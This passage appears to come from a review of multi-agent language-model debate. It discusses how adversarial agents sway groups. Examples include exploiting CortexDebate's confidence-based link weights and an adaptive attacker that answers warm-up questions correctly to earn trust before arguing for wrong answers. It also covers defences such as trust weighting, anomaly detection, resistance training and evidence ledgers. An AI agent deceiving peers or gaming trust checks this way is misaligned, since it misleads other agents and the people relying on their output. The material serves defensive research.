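According to the Friedkin-Johnsen equations, if agents have a susceptibility of 0.6, the adversary in the ring has a 20% share of the group's average belief, only slightly below the 23% it would have if everyone read everyone. Its influence in the ring falls mostly on its neighbours. It accounts for a third of each neighbour's final belief and under 1% of the belief of the agent opposite. With everyone connected, it accounts for a seventh of every honest agent's belief. A ring may therefore protect a majority vote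 well, but it exposes the two agents next to the adversary to more influence.

Sparse links create a different problem if agents have to pass on one another's messages, because a liar can change the messages it passes on. Anand and Pappas explain that agreement despite *f* liars then requires at least 2*f* + 1 separate routes between any two agents that have no direct link. A ring has only two routes between any two agents, so it can't guarantee agreement with even one liar.

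### Silencing an agent

A system can silence an agent for a round instead of cutting links permanently. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three models forecast how 20 economic events would affect inflation. After the first round, a judge model ranked the agents, and the lowest-ranked one sat out the second. The system also tended to let higher-ranked agents speak earlier.

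Disagreement shrank considerably more than in an ordinary debate. The reduction in the variance of the forecasts was 0.29 higher, on a scale from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (complete agreement). But removing an agent can reduce the variance even if no agent changes its forecast. If the forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, removing the third agent cuts the variance by more than 95%.

Zargari Marandi measured convergence, not accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the judge silenced the right agents. Silencing an agent briefly is less damaging than expelling it, because the agent can return with its evidence. But in a two-round debate, an agent that misses the second round never gets to reply.

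### Weighted links in CortexDebate

*CortexDebate* chooses new links in every round. For each pair of agents, the system of Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimates how useful it would be for one to read the other:

weight = credibility × reliability × difference / self-orientation

Credibility depends on the model's size and the amount of its training data. Reliability is the agent's average stated confidence in its own answers, although elsewhere in debate research the word means measured accuracy. Difference (which Sun and colleagues call intimacy) rises as the two agents' texts become less alike. Self-orientation counts the exchanges the agent has missed, so agents that take part more get more weight. The printed formula divides by zero for an agent that has missed none, so a working program has to handle that case separately.

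Each agent then reads only the peers whose weights are at least average. If an agent's four peers have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the agent reads the last two.

Sun and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. *CortexDebate* averaged 69.4%, compared with 60.5% when every agent read every other agent and 62.7% with sparse, unweighted links. It also cut the text each agent had to read by as much as 71%. When the researchers chose links by the agents' stated confidence alone, the average was 62.1%, so the other factors contributed.

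None of the agents was hostile, though, and an adversary could probably exploit the formula. Model size hardly affects the result. If models with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters were both trained on 10 trillion tokens, the larger one would have only about 5% more credibility. Confidence and difference can vary much more. An adversary that claims 80% confidence and whose text has a similarity of 0.3 to the reader's gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 from these two factors, while an honest peer with 60% confidence and a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reader would then be more likely to hear from the adversary.

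### The trust-adaptive defence

Abedini and colleagues base each agent's weight on its answers to questions that the system's owner can mark, a measure that is harder to fake. In the *warm-up* version, each agent first answers ten such questions. The owner squares the agent's accuracy to get its trust weight, so eight correct answers give a weight of 0.64 and five give 0.25. The weights then stay fixed.

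During the debate, the program labels every message with its sender's weight. Each agent sees its peers' weights but not its own. Its prompt includes instructions to rank its peers by trust, add up the weights behind each option, and follow the trusted agents instead of the simple majority.

The *sparse* version has no warm-up, and every agent starts with a weight of 0.5. The owner marks a random 20% of the real questions and, after each one, raises the weights of agents that were right and lowers the weights of those that were wrong. Only the answer an agent gave before the debate counts, so an honest agent doesn't lose trust when an adversary misleads it. A third version starts with the warm-up and then keeps adjusting the weights in this way.

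An *adaptive* attacker knows when the warm-up takes place. It answers the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust and then argues for wrong answers. The table shows how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
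| Ordinary attacker, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up and sparse | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The warm-up worked very well against an ordinary attacker but was far worse than no defence against an adaptive one. An attacker that gets all ten warm-up questions right has a weight of 1, more than an honest agent that gets eight right, and all agents are prompted to follow the most trusted ones. Without a defence, GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead, but it became the easiest once the attacker had earned its trust.

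Continuing to adjust the weights undid most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues mention this for GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. The comparison with no defence is fair because, without the defence, there is no warm-up for an attacker to exploit.

If people mark a random fifth of the real questions, an attacker that lies on only one important question has an 80% chance of escaping marking. The marking would also come too late to stop the lie. Marking this many real questions may be realistic only for routine work that people already audit.

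### Attention scores and anomaly detection

Other defences examine messages or patterns of communication, so they don't depend on known answers. One, a 2025 trust score cited by Abedini and colleagues, estimates how credible each message is from a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects what the model is processing. An agent's operator could compute the score with its own model, so it is more practical than a lie-detecting probe that has to run inside the sender. But a message can be false without looking unusual to the model that reads it, especially if that model shares the mistake.

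The other defence, G-Safeguard, represents the debate as a graph in which agents are points and their messages are links. A graph neural network uses information about each agent and those around it to flag agents that behave abnormally, which the system then isolates. This could catch a group of colluders whose individual messages look harmless.

Abedini and colleagues object that methods that cut links sacrifice communication for safety and ignore differences in how agents normally behave. An expert agent that contradicts all the others may look as abnormal as an adversary. If the system isolates the expert, the other agents can't hear its evidence, which is worse than trimming its report from the final average.

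### Training agents to resist and accept persuasion

Limiting links and weights leaves the agents' own judgment unchanged. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to improve that judgment, so that agents would reject bad arguments and still accept good ones. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some resisting the other model and some giving in. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by later replies in its branch of the conversation. A reply that kept a correct answer therefore scored better than one that abandoned it.

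The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should give in. Average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9% on a balanced test. Training only on resistance also protected models against misinformation, but made them reject good corrections.

Before balanced training, a team of Llama 3.1 70B and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.7 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong model spoke first. The training almost eliminated this difference and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. These models are old and the gain is modest, but unlike prompts that make agents stubborn, balanced training leaves them open to correction.

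The trained models changed their answers when they found the alternative more plausible than their own, and how confident the other model sounded mattered less. This training should help against an agent that merely sounds certain, but not against a misconception the trained model already finds plausible. It also works only for agents the designer can train.

### Teams that hold back their best member

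A group that discounts every outlying view also discounts its best member's view when that member disagrees with the rest. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) found that teams of language models performed 6.3 to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told which agent was the expert. The teams compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more.

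The same habit made the teams more robust to adversarial input. A compromise reduces the effect of an unusual answer, whether it comes from an expert or a liar. If one agent reports 0.9 and four report 0.4, their average is 0.5, which is good if the first agent is lying but bad if it alone knows the answer. Telling the team which agent was the expert didn't solve the problem, which is another reason to apply reliability weights in the final vote.

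Pappu and colleagues recommend comparing every team with its best member working alone. If one agent is much better than the others and the designer knows which one, using it alone may be the safest way to limit the others' influence.

### Facts that disappear during a debate

Agents can also drop the evidence that would show who was right as they talk. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to ethical dilemmas and news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could change how someone judged the issue. They divided the facts among agents, assigned each agent a position, and checked after each round which facts the agents still mentioned.

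Before the debate, the group almost always mentioned all the critical facts. The table shows how many critical facts from the news stories at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds. In the tree and the chain, each agent received messages from only some of its peers.

| Model | Everyone connected | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
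| Qwen 3.5 | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

Sparse links slightly increased the loss of evidence. Some of the loss is just summarising, since an agent that stops mentioning a fact may still have taken it into account. But most of it came from the interaction between agents. GPT-4.1's agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts in the full debate, compared with only 19.2% when they worked for three rounds without reading one another.

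It probably affected the answers too. Wan and colleagues chose dilemmas that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After debating the same dilemmas, the groups got 19.2% of them wrong.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but barely changed how many facts survived, so disagreement alone is not enough to preserve evidence. Mixing models from different companies helped somewhat. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT models kept 35.7%, although the models' individual tendencies could explain much of that difference.

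Wan and colleagues also gave one agent in a fully connected GPT-4.1 group a falsehood to promote. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents included it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these falsehoods when it read the complete article alone.

Wan and colleagues suggest a shared evidence ledger as one remedy. The program could record every fact and its source outside the conversation and show the full list to each agent in every round. *MediHive* already keeps a permanent record, but after the first round of revision its agents read only the previous round's messages, so a fact that every agent omits in one round may never return. With a ledger in every prompt, an agent could still argue that a fact was irrelevant, but it couldn't remove the fact by persuading its peers to stop mentioning it. The program would have to check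 each entry against its source, or the ledger would also preserve an adversary's false claims.
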